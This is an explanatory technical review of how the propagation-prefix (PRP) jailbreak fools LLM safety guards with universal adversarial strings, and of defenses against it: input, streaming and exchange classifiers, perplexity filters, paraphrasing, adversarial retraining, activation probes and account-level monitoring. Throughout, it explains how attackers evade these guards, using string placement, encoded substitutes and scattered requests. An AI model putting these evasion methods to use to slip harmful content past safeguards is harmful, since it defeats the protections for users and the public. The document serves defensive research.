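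The more favourable reading is that most attackers are unprepared. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested existing jailbreaks against complete systems with input and output filters, and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. Earlier studies attacked models without filters, so they may have overestimated how often these jailbreaks succeed in practice. Detection by at least one filter is a generous standard, however, because a developer who wants that coverage has to run all the filters and accept their combined false alarms. Xin and colleagues also see room for a better balance between catching attacks and sparing harmless users.

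The researchers who developed the attacks also see some value in guards. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but useful, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. McKenzie and colleagues still consider defense in depth sound, and want developers to test the whole system against people who understand it.

Both readings can be right about the same guard, because they concern different attackers. Take the Vicuna figures and suppose that a service receives 1,000 harmful requests, all with a jailbreak as good as GCG. Without a guard, about 900 succeed. With the Llama 2 guard, and with 5% of the attackers using PRP, the number is about

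$$950 \times 0.16 + 50 \times 0.80 = 192.$$

The guard prevents over three quarters of the successes, even though it barely hinders the 50 attackers who use PRP. If half of the attackers use PRP, the number of successes rises to 480. Universal strings are easy to share, so a guard can quickly lose value after someone publishes a working string, even if the guard itself has not changed.

The average also matters more for some harms than for others. Blocking most phishing emails prevents most of the damage they would do. But one attacker who gets instructions for a biological weapon can pass them on to people who could never have beaten the guard themselves. For harms of that kind, the relevant figure is the guard's miss rate against the most capable attacker.

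## Screening the request and judging the answer in context

A PRP attack is visible to anyone who reads the prompt. The propagation prefix contains the universal string, often several times, and the jailbreak and the harmful question follow it. The output guard misses all this only because it never receives the prompt. The obvious fix is to show the prompt to a guard as well, and Anthropic has published detailed tests of systems that do this.

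### What an input classifier can catch

An input classifier might detect the harmful question in a PRP prompt despite the jailbreak, or it might detect the prompt's structure, a series of exchanges in which every answer opens with the same meaningless text. If it blocks the prompt for either reason, the protected model never copies that text into an answer, where it could fool the output guard.

Let $i$ be the share of PRP prompts that the input classifier misses. The success formula for PRP then becomes

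$$\text{success} = i \, c\,[\,qu + (1 - q)\,m\,].$$

PRP succeeded 78% of the time in the earlier worked example, which used invented values. An input classifier that misses one prompt in ten would lower this to 7.8%, even if the output guard remained just as easy to fool.

As with the output guard, the miss rate that matters for an input classifier is the one on prompts written to get past it. An input classifier is in one respect more exposed than an output guard, because the attacker writes the text it reads directly. To reach an output guard, he has to get the protected model to copy a string correctly. STACK defeated a system that screened both requests and answers, so adding an input classifier isn't enough if it is easy to fool.

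The input classifier also has to predict what the protected model will do with a prompt. It can't block every prompt whose examples share an opening, because people commonly give a model examples of the format they want. The library's help desk prompt does this harmlessly, and it has the same structure as a propagation prefix.

### Training a guard on written rules

The Constitutional Classifiers of January 2025 combine an input classifier with an output classifier. Both learn from synthetic data that language models generate from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The constitution permits explaining school-level chemistry and listing common medications, for example, but restricts acquiring controlled chemicals.

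Sharma and colleagues generated requests for each category, and then harmful and harmless answers to them, using a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. Another model removed any refusals. The team created more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and had a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They also added ordinary harmless conversations so that the classifiers would not learn to block everything that sounds technical. When the policy changes or a new weakness appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new data.

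The input classifier has an extra task, which is the part most relevant to PRP. It was also trained to block requests that try to set up coded communication, or that disguise the answer so that nobody could understand it without seeing the request. This protects the output classifier from prompts designed to get around it.

A propagation prefix is also designed to get around the output classifier, but PRP's answer is in plain language apart from the gibberish string at the top. A classifier trained to notice codes might treat that string as suspicious, or it might find no code and let the prompt through. The paper doesn't test this.

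Sharma and colleagues measured what each classifier contributed, using a random tenth of the prompts from a large red-teaming exercise in which people who knew how the system was built tried to break it for money. Without classifiers, the safety-trained model gave a harmful answer to 14% of these prompts. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. So the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had passed the input classifier. The 14% rate was low partly because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers.

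In the exercise, an estimated 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most questions in a field. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Most of the best-scoring reports relied on harmless-sounding paraphrases or very long answers, which exploited the grading more than any weakness in the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bug bounty on the first-generation system produced one universal jailbreak, possibly in a later competition than this exercise.

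However, the system that these participants attacked would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for it to be deployed. A more practical version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The participants never attacked that version, so its robustness results come from automated tests.

### Stopping an answer partway

Users of a chat assistant expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier of 2025 is a streaming classifier, which does not wait for the complete answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate exceeds a threshold.

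Let $s_t$ be the score after token $t$, and let $\theta$ be the threshold. An answer of $T$ tokens reaches the user in full only if

$$\max_{1 \le t \le T} s_t \le \theta.$$

Each score depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a string placed after the harmful text cannot lower the maximum score already reached, however strong the string is. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the harmful text pushes the score to 0.9 at token 120. A string that begins at token 200 might have lowered a guard's verdict on the complete answer, but this system has already stopped by then.

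However, if a string occupies the first 20 tokens of the answer, it is part of the classifier's input for every later score, and a strong enough string could keep all of those scores below 0.5. PRP puts its string at the start of the answer, so streaming does not rule out the attack.

Streaming still makes the string's task harder. Against an ordinary output guard, the string has to produce one favourable verdict. Against a streaming classifier, it has to keep the score down at every token. If each token of a 300-token answer had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a stop, the classifier would stop

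$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%$$

of answers, compared with 0.1% for a single verdict. The real difference is probably smaller, because the scores at neighbouring tokens are similar. McKenzie and colleagues also had trouble transferring strings placed at the start of an answer. If that is generally true, streaming leaves an attacker without access to the guard only the placement that transfers badly.

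The training had to reflect the way the classifier works in use. Sharma and colleagues could train each token's score directly, which is stable, or train the highest score so far, which matches the stopping rule but lets the model learn from only one token at a time. They began with the direct scores and gradually shifted to the maximum:

$$p_t = (1 - \omega)\, s_t + \omega \max_{k \le t} s_k,$$

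where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

A streaming classifier can also stop an answer too late, after the user has read something harmful. To check this, the team took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took the answers that the output classifier had caught and cut each one off where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model judged 117 of the shortened answers still harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. These are in addition to the attempts that the system missed entirely.

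An output guard also depends on the software around it. One participant in the red-teaming exercise appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Reading the answer together with the request

Separate input and output classifiers each check one side of an exchange without the other as context. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by having the model answer in harmless-sounding substitutes for sensitive terms. Such an answer can look innocent without the prompt that defines the substitutes, and the prompt may look innocent too if it contains only a list of words. Attackers also got past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a request through a longer text for the model to reassemble.

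Even with better training, an output classifier that sees only the answer will misjudge some cases. If the same answer $r$ is harmful after the prompt $p_1$ and harmless after $p_2$, a guard that computes $G(r)$ must give the same verdict in both cases and will be wrong in one. An exchange classifier computes $G(p, r)$, so it can judge the two cases differently.

The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues introduced in January 2026 first checks the request alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the request as context. It needed no special training because the team's existing input classifier worked well when they showed it the answer too.

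Against PRP, an exchange classifier has much more evidence than an output guard. It can see the examples in the prefix, the jailbreak, the harmful question and an answer that starts with the same odd string as the examples. But it reads the attacker's request and the answer as one sequence, so a string in the request can influence the verdict on the answer even if the protected model never copies it. A low copying probability $q$ therefore no longer protects the defender. Whether an exchange classifier resists PRP better than an output guard depends on whether its training taught it to use the extra evidence and ignore such strings.

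The protected model performs worse when it has to disguise its answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that require this on Claude Opus 4, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A developer might hope that any jailbreak complicated enough to beat the classifiers would also impair the model too much for it to be dangerous.

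The hope that jailbreaks make models less capable has weakened as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models answering biology questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, but Opus 4.6, with its longest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. The losses were larger on questions that need more reasoning. The questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and all the models came from one developer. Still, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.

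### Vulnerabilities, costs and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by paying people to attack them. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Added computing (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
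|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half the vulnerability rate of the older design, and the production system had about a quarter, but these rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. The production system had one in 198,000 queries, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.8 per 100,000, higher than the rate measured for the older design. If the production system and the older design were equally robust, the production system would still have had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15%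 of the time.

Combining the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence that exchange classifiers help. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable about 4% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the queries are independent, and a participant often sends many variations of the same idea.

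The protected models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because their earlier work suggested that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. They also changed the exercise for the last two systems: they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the largest reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes could have made vulnerabilities easier to find, in which case the improvement was larger than the table shows. But the new questions might have been harder.

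The total number of queries depends partly on the classifiers. The team counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the free access for something else. If a classifier refused less often, this rule would exclude more people, perhaps including some who were good at avoiding refusals.

The evidence on how long attacks take to find is mixed. Participants found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions for the older design, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty program that finds no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that none exists. For the production system, the paper reports no universal jailbreak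 after an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one high-risk vulnerability found took 30 hours.

The fall in costs is much clearer than the gain in robustness. A single exchange classifier is expensive because a fairly large model has to check every conversation. In the two-stage version, a cheaper model checks everything and sends only suspicious conversations to the larger one. The cheap model costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the cost relative to running the larger model on everything is

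$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \approx 0.43.$$

The team reduced computing further by using newer models and a more efficient implementation. The production system replaces the first-stage model with an activation probe, a small classifier that runs on the protected model's internal states, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computing required.

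Two stages arranged this way do not multiply the protection, even when their errors are independent. A conversation that the first stage considers harmless never reaches the second, so an attacker can win by fooling either stage. If the first stage misses a share $m_1$ of attacks and the second misses a share $m_2$ of those it receives, the system misses

$$m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2.$$

With $m_1 = 0.05$ and $m_2 = 0.10$, the two stages together miss 14.5% of attacks, while the second stage would miss 10% if it checked everything. To keep $m_1$ small, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flagged user notices nothing unless the second stage also raises a flag.

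The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Against that version, the drop is about 32%. The production system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier alone. The 0.38% was an estimate from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals.

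None of these tests measures PRP separately from other attacks. Participants could use any method they liked, and neither paper reports how often anyone tried to pass a universal string through the protected model. A direct test would run PRP against an output classifier, a pair of separate classifiers and an exchange classifier, all protecting the same model and set to the same false positive rate. Until someone does this, the case for using exchange classifiers against PRP depends on the extra evidence they receive and their results against other attacks.

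### A theoretical limit on weaker guards

Guards are usually smaller and cheaper to run than the models they protect. The production system's second stage, for example, is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that guards the larger Sonnet 4.5. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no amount of training can make such an arrangement safe for every possible model.

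Their main theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt. Under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, for any source of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for that model that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the harmless ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes a known amount of work to solve but is quick to create. The puzzle is to compute

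$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes $p$ and $q$. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. Someone who knows the primes can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The answer is then $2^4 = 16$, without the ten squarings. With primes hundreds of digits long and a huge $t$, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

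In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request and hides it in the word choices of a prompt. The key is the solution to a puzzle. The protected model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers guards that read the answer together with the prompt, as exchange classifiers do. It holds even if the guard has more computing time than the model. For this theorem, however, they construct both the model and the standard of harm, so that an answer counts as harmful because of a message that no efficient guard can find.

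Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems show only that some models are impossible to filter. They acknowledge that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way. Chat assistants don't search ordinary prompts for hidden puzzles. A developer can still build a useful guard for a particular model but can't expect a proof that the same approach will work for all models.

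A milder version of the same gap exists in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so a guard based on Haiku may not be able to read a message that the protected model understands. The guard can still block text that looks encoded, as Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to do. This would fail against Ball and colleagues' construction, where the harmful prompt looks ordinary. PRP's string is far easier to notice because it is usually gibberish.

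### After the evasions of 2026

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that automated attacks got past deployed classifiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this for Anthropic's exchange classifier. UK AISI told both companies about its attack before publication, and both developed countermeasures against that specific attack.

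UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. An automated search on a live system usually fails many times before it succeeds. A classifier that judges each request separately misses this pattern, but a provider that counts the failures can notice the search and close the account. UK AISI's own accounts were exempt from such bans, and it says an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags.

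Closing accounts after repeated flagged attempts can make a search for vulnerabilities much less practical. Cunningham and colleagues' participants needed about 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk vulnerability in the production system. If every attempt were flagged and the provider closed each account after 100 flags, the same number of attempts would require nearly 2,000 accounts. Attackers can spread their requests over many accounts, so the provider also has to connect requests from users who appear unrelated.

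*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for coordinated attacks across requests. It stores new requests with earlier ones on similar subjects and occasionally sends a suspicious group to a second monitor, which judges whether the requests belong to a coordinated attack. In tests on 50 distributed cyberattack tasks, it detected more misuse, stopped attacks earlier and disrupted fewer harmless conversations than a monitor that judged each conversation alone. It caused little delay for most traffic. The paper concludes that the method helps but "does not solve" distributed misuse.

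Anthropic already investigates repeated violations and may act against the account, according to its *Building Safeguards for Claude*. It also pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks, and this monitoring could reveal a universal string in circulation. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers after checking their organisation and its security, so that stricter classifiers do not have to block legitimate researchers.

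These measures work less well against PRP than against a search on the live system. A PRP attacker can prepare the string where the provider can't see it, and then needs only a few requests to try it. Monitoring is more likely to work once people start using the string, because the same unusual text will appear in requests from otherwise unrelated accounts.

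## Filtering the string, retraining the guard and reading activations

PRP works only if the string reaches the guard intact and the guard responds to it as the attacker planned. A developer can therefore try to catch or disrupt the string before the guard reads the answer, or train the guard to resist it. Mangaokar and colleagues suggested filtering and retraining as future work but tested neither. A developer can also add a check that reads something other than the answer's text, since the attacker didn't design the string to fool that check.

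### Detecting improbable text

PRP's strings are usually gibberish, which a language model predicts badly. Perplexity measures how badly. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A perplexity filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets the threshold at the lowest value that blocks none of the unattacked samples.

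Take an answer of 300 tokens that begins with a 20-token string. Suppose each ordinary token has a probability of one in ten and each token of the string one in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole answer is then

$$10^{(280 \times 1 \, + \, 20 \times 4)/300} = 10^{1.2} \approx 16,$$

compared with 10 for ordinary text. Many harmless answers would also reach 16, so this filter would miss the string or block too much. But if the filter looks at ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest value, it finds a perplexity of 10,000. *LatentBreak* (2025) used a ten-token window like this on prompts, and it cut the success of four existing attacks to near zero.

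To use such a filter on answers, the developer has to compute the perplexity without including the prompt. A PRP prompt already contains the string, so a model given the prompt would easily predict the copy in the answer.

The filter needs little compute because a small model can calculate the probabilities in one pass. Its main drawback is false alarms, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) identified as a limit on any filter. A short window probably makes them more common, since a single serial number or chemical formula in an otherwise ordinary answer can exceed the threshold.

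### Strings that look natural

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a string that both fools the guard and has low perplexity. This was difficult in 2023, when *Baseline Defenses* found that GCG's success rate dropped as the search gave more weight to low perplexity. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reported that a filter separated adversarial prompts from natural ones perfectly until the researchers adapted the attack, which then produced prompts with much lower perplexity than the natural ones. The task was artificial because the forbidden output was just the word "purple", and this probably made it easier to satisfy both goals.

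*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) then found natural-looking suffixes that a standard perplexity filter was not enough to stop, but their advantage did not carry over to Llama Guard 3 when it checked the output. A PRP attacker would therefore still need a string that both looks natural and fools the guard.

Natural strings might also be easier for the protected model to copy, because it can copy meaningful words through the second route that Feucht and colleagues found. But the model may paraphrase a meaningful string, and the new wording might not fool the guard.

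Jailbreaks written in ordinary language don't trigger these filters. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records at five thresholds. The detector flagged none of them at any threshold, though 346 were successful jailbreaks. The paper notes that the detector worked as intended, since it was designed to catch a different class of attack. Against PRP, a perplexity filter hinders the attacker only as long as natural-looking universal strings are hard to find.

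### Cleaning the answer before the check

A developer can also have another model paraphrase the answer and show the guard only the paraphrase. If the guard approves the paraphrase, the user receives the original answer, so harmless answers lose no quality. Paraphrasing is meant to lower $u$, the guard's miss rate on answers that carry the string. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) explains that rewriting destroys a trigger that depends on exact tokens but preserves one that works through its meaning.

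Paraphrasing takes much more compute and time than measuring perplexity, because a second model has to rewrite every answer while the user waits. That model might also soften the harmful details, so the guard would approve a milder text than the one the user receives.

Deleting suspicious text takes less computation, but how well it works depends on the model that receives the remaining text. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) studied judges, which are language models that mark answers to maths and similar questions as correct or incorrect. Developers use the judges' verdicts to train other models. Like a guard, a judge compares the scores of "Yes" and "No".

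Li and colleagues found their strings by sampling text to which the judges assigned high probability. These strings had perplexities between about 1 and 100, compared with what the team says are millions for gradient-based attacks, so a perplexity filter would miss most of the sampled strings. The team instead removed every string that contained unusual symbols, formatting markers, references to the answer key or words that state a verdict.

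On Omni-Judge, a specialised judge built on Llama 3, this reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted from 30.4% to 1.4%. On Qwen3-30B, a general model, the share fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. The strings that fooled Omni-Judge mostly imitated formatting that a normal answer would not contain. Qwen3-30B also accepted ordinary text, which a filter can't remove without removing normal answers too.

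In these tests, each string replaced the whole answer. In PRP, the guard also reads the harmful text that follows the string, so these percentages don't estimate PRP's success. Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to PRP, in which they attached their strings to complete wrong solutions. Omni-Judge accepted 58.1% of these, although it had looked safer in the replacement test, while the Qwen and Gemma judges accepted at most 23%.

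A guard can also judge an answer in pieces and use the worst score. A string at the top would then affect only the first piece's verdict. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested a version of this on Shieldstral, a guard with 3 billion parameters. The attacks attached extra material to a harmful request so that the guard would judge a harmless passage instead. Splitting the text wherever a listed suspicious marker appeared lowered their success rate from 75.0% to 23.4%. Nearly all the remaining successes came from two types of attack whose markers were not on the list.

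Fixed-length pieces would not require a list, but each piece of a harmful answer might look harmless on its own. An attacker could also try to get the protected model to repeat the string throughout its answer, though the model could make a copying mistake in each repetition. The guard also has to run once per piece, and each run could raise a false alarm.

### Retraining the guard

Adversarial training tries to lower $u$ by changing the guard itself. The developer searches for a universal string against the current guard, puts it in front of harmful answers, and trains the guard to label them harmful anyway. The next search then runs against the improved guard. With $\theta$ for the guard's weights, and $R$ and $T$ again for the sample of harmful answers and the template, the aim is

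$$\min_\theta \; \max_D \; \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} -\ln P_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid T(D \cdot r)).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging string, and the outer minimum is the guard's training. The training set also needs harmless answers, some with adversarial strings added, because a guard that blocked everything would satisfy the formula perfectly.

The search takes the most compute, as Mangaokar and colleagues pointed out. At the rate they reported for their largest guard, finding a thousand strings would take up to about 4,700 GPU-hours. A developer can avoid most of this computation by collecting strings once and training on that fixed set, but the guard might then learn to recognise those strings and remain vulnerable to new ones.

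Guards seem to do worse on attacks they have not seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guards on 1,445 prompts. The guard with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

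Li and colleagues tested the risk by retraining judges on strings from some model families and evaluating them on strings from others. Their results also show that filtering and retraining fix different weaknesses. Each figure in the table is the share of questions on which the judge accepted at least one unfamiliar string as a correct answer.

| Judge | No defense | Suspicious strings removed | Retrained, ordinary sampling | Retrained, balanced sampling |
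|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 1.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 94.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Retraining almost eliminated the weakness that remained in Qwen3-30B after filtering. With ordinary sampling, Omni-Judge learned to reject every string from its training set but did slightly worse than before on unfamiliar ones. Most of its training strings worked in similar ways. Balanced sampling sorted the same strings into nine classes and weighted the classes equally, which helped considerably.

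A few varied strings worked better than many similar ones. Training Omni-Judge on ten strings from different classes left a rate of 4.0%, while training it on the ten strings that had fooled judges on the most questions left 98.2%, far worse than no training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values may not repeat, but the difference is very large.

The team also searched for new strings against the retrained judges and found none that worked. This is encouraging for Qwen3-30B but means little for Omni-Judge, against which the same method had found no string that worked on more than one question even before the retraining. Omni-Judge did less well against 3,954 new strings the team found using other models. At least one of them worked on 12.3% of questions after balanced training and on about 31% after ordinary training.

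Kanwat applied adversarial training to actual guards. The training set for Shieldstral had 16,250 examples, a mixture of clean texts, attacked texts and harmless texts with similar formatting. For a text $c$ with parts $s$, the guard learned to match the score

$$\text{target}(c) = \max\left(f_0(c), \; \max_s f_0(s)\right),$$

where $f_0$ is the harm score from the original guard. In other words, the retrained guard should rate the whole text as at least as harmful as its worst part. It learns in training to do what the splitting method does at run time, without needing a list of markers.

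On types of attack not included in the training, the attackers' success rate fell from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. The guard's accuracy on ordinary text changed little, though the test was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. When Kanwat instead trained the guard to score only the original request, it learned to ignore attached material even when that material was the harmful part. It flagged 0.8% of such texts, while the original guard had flagged all of them.

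The same training caused a larger increase in false alarms on other guards. On the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, it cut the attackers' success rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the guard flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that carried harmless attack material, up from 2.4%. On a small version of Qwen3Guard, false alarms on such texts rose from 10.5% to 25.9%. Kanwat doesn't know why. Few ordinary users would send such texts, so the effect on real traffic is probably smaller.

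An adaptive automated search, with up to 300 queries per request and access to the guard's score, still got 47 of 50 harmful requests past the retrained Shieldstral. It usually succeeded by putting the extra material in a position that fewer than 2% of the attacked training examples had used. For 26 of the 47 requests, plain harmless text was enough.

This result may overstate the danger from PRP. The search tailored its text to each request, while a PRP attacker needs one string that works on answers he hasn't seen. A retrained guard could be easy to fool on any given text even if no universal string works against it. Neither study tested this, since Kanwat's attacks targeted the screening of requests, and Li and colleagues studied judges that grade correctness.

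### Reading the protected model's activations

Filtering and retraining still leave the decision to a model that reads the answer as text. An activation probe reads the protected model's internal state while it processes the conversation. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

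$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b).$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues trained such a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, using labelled conversations. In training, they averaged its scores over 16 tokens so a single odd token would not cause a false alarm.

The protected model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. However, only someone who runs the protected model can read its activations, and a developer has to train a new probe for each new model.

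The attacker chose PRP's string for its effect on the guard and has no particular reason to expect the same effect on the protected model's activations. The string could still affect the probe by accident, because the protected model reads it in the prompt and writes it in the answer. But a string that greatly increases the guard's miss rate may barely change the probe's, and layered defenses need this kind of independence.

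Cunningham and colleagues looked for this difference in about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They compared the probe with two external classifiers, language models of different sizes that read the conversation as text. The two external classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. All three had learned from similar data, so the lower correlation probably comes from the probe reading activations instead of text.

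They take this as evidence that the probe and the classifier make more independent errors. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because they measured how similarly the systems ranked all the exchanges, including those that both judged correctly. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's gave a lower attack success rate than either alone. The rate was also lower than for the average of the two external classifiers, which takes more compute to run. But they chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to test it, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

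When the system averages the two scores, a string that lowers the guard's score far enough can still get a harmful answer through. Suppose positive scores mean "block", and a harmful answer gets 4 from the guard and 3 from the probe. A string that lowers the guard's score to −2 leaves an average of 0.5, so the system still blocks the answer. A string that lowers it to −5 brings the average to −1, and the answer passes even though the probe's score is still 3. Blocking whenever either score is positive would stop the answer in both cases, but it would also block every harmless answer that either check wrongly flags.

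The 7,000 exchanges were static jailbreaks, so their writers were not responding to the combination under test. Low correlation on such data doesn't show that the errors would stay independent if someone attacked the probe and the classifier together. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), whose work informed the probes that Google deployed, say in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

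Probes can also fail without an adaptive attacker. Kramár and colleagues tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of harmful requests placed in very long stretches of code, because averaging dilutes the effect of a short passage, as it does when a filter measures the perplexity of a long text containing a short string. A probe that used the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed only 3%.

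When their probe passed its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair also had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. So two developers have found that a probe and a language model work better together, at least on attacks that nobody had adapted to the pair.

### A filter that no string can persuade

Ordinary software can check an answer against a fixed list. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets, including an access token, in a model's instructions. An automated attacker tried to extract them, learning from each failure. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself failed in fewer than 300 rounds of ten attacks. A screen on incoming requests, which combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier, failed after 39 rounds.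 A filter that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

No universal string can exist for such a filter. If an answer $r$ contains a listed secret, then so does $D \cdot r$, whatever $D$ is:

$$G(r) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; G(D \cdot r) = 1.$$

The list guarantees by construction that adding text can never turn a block into a pass. Kanwat's training target is meant to teach a language model roughly the same property.

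The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the experimenters detected leaks with the same kind of text matching that the filter uses. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that an answer spelling out a secret letter by letter could pass the filter and go uncounted. The number of attacks is also unclear, since the paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. Some caution is also reasonable because several of the authors work for Swept AI, a security testing company that the paper recommends.

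The larger problem for a guard is that a developer can't list all harmful advice the way they can list the exact characters of an access token, because something like a phishing email can take endless forms. The developer could block known universal strings instead. This would stop attackers who reuse a published string, but an attacker with a few GPUs could find a new one in about an hour.
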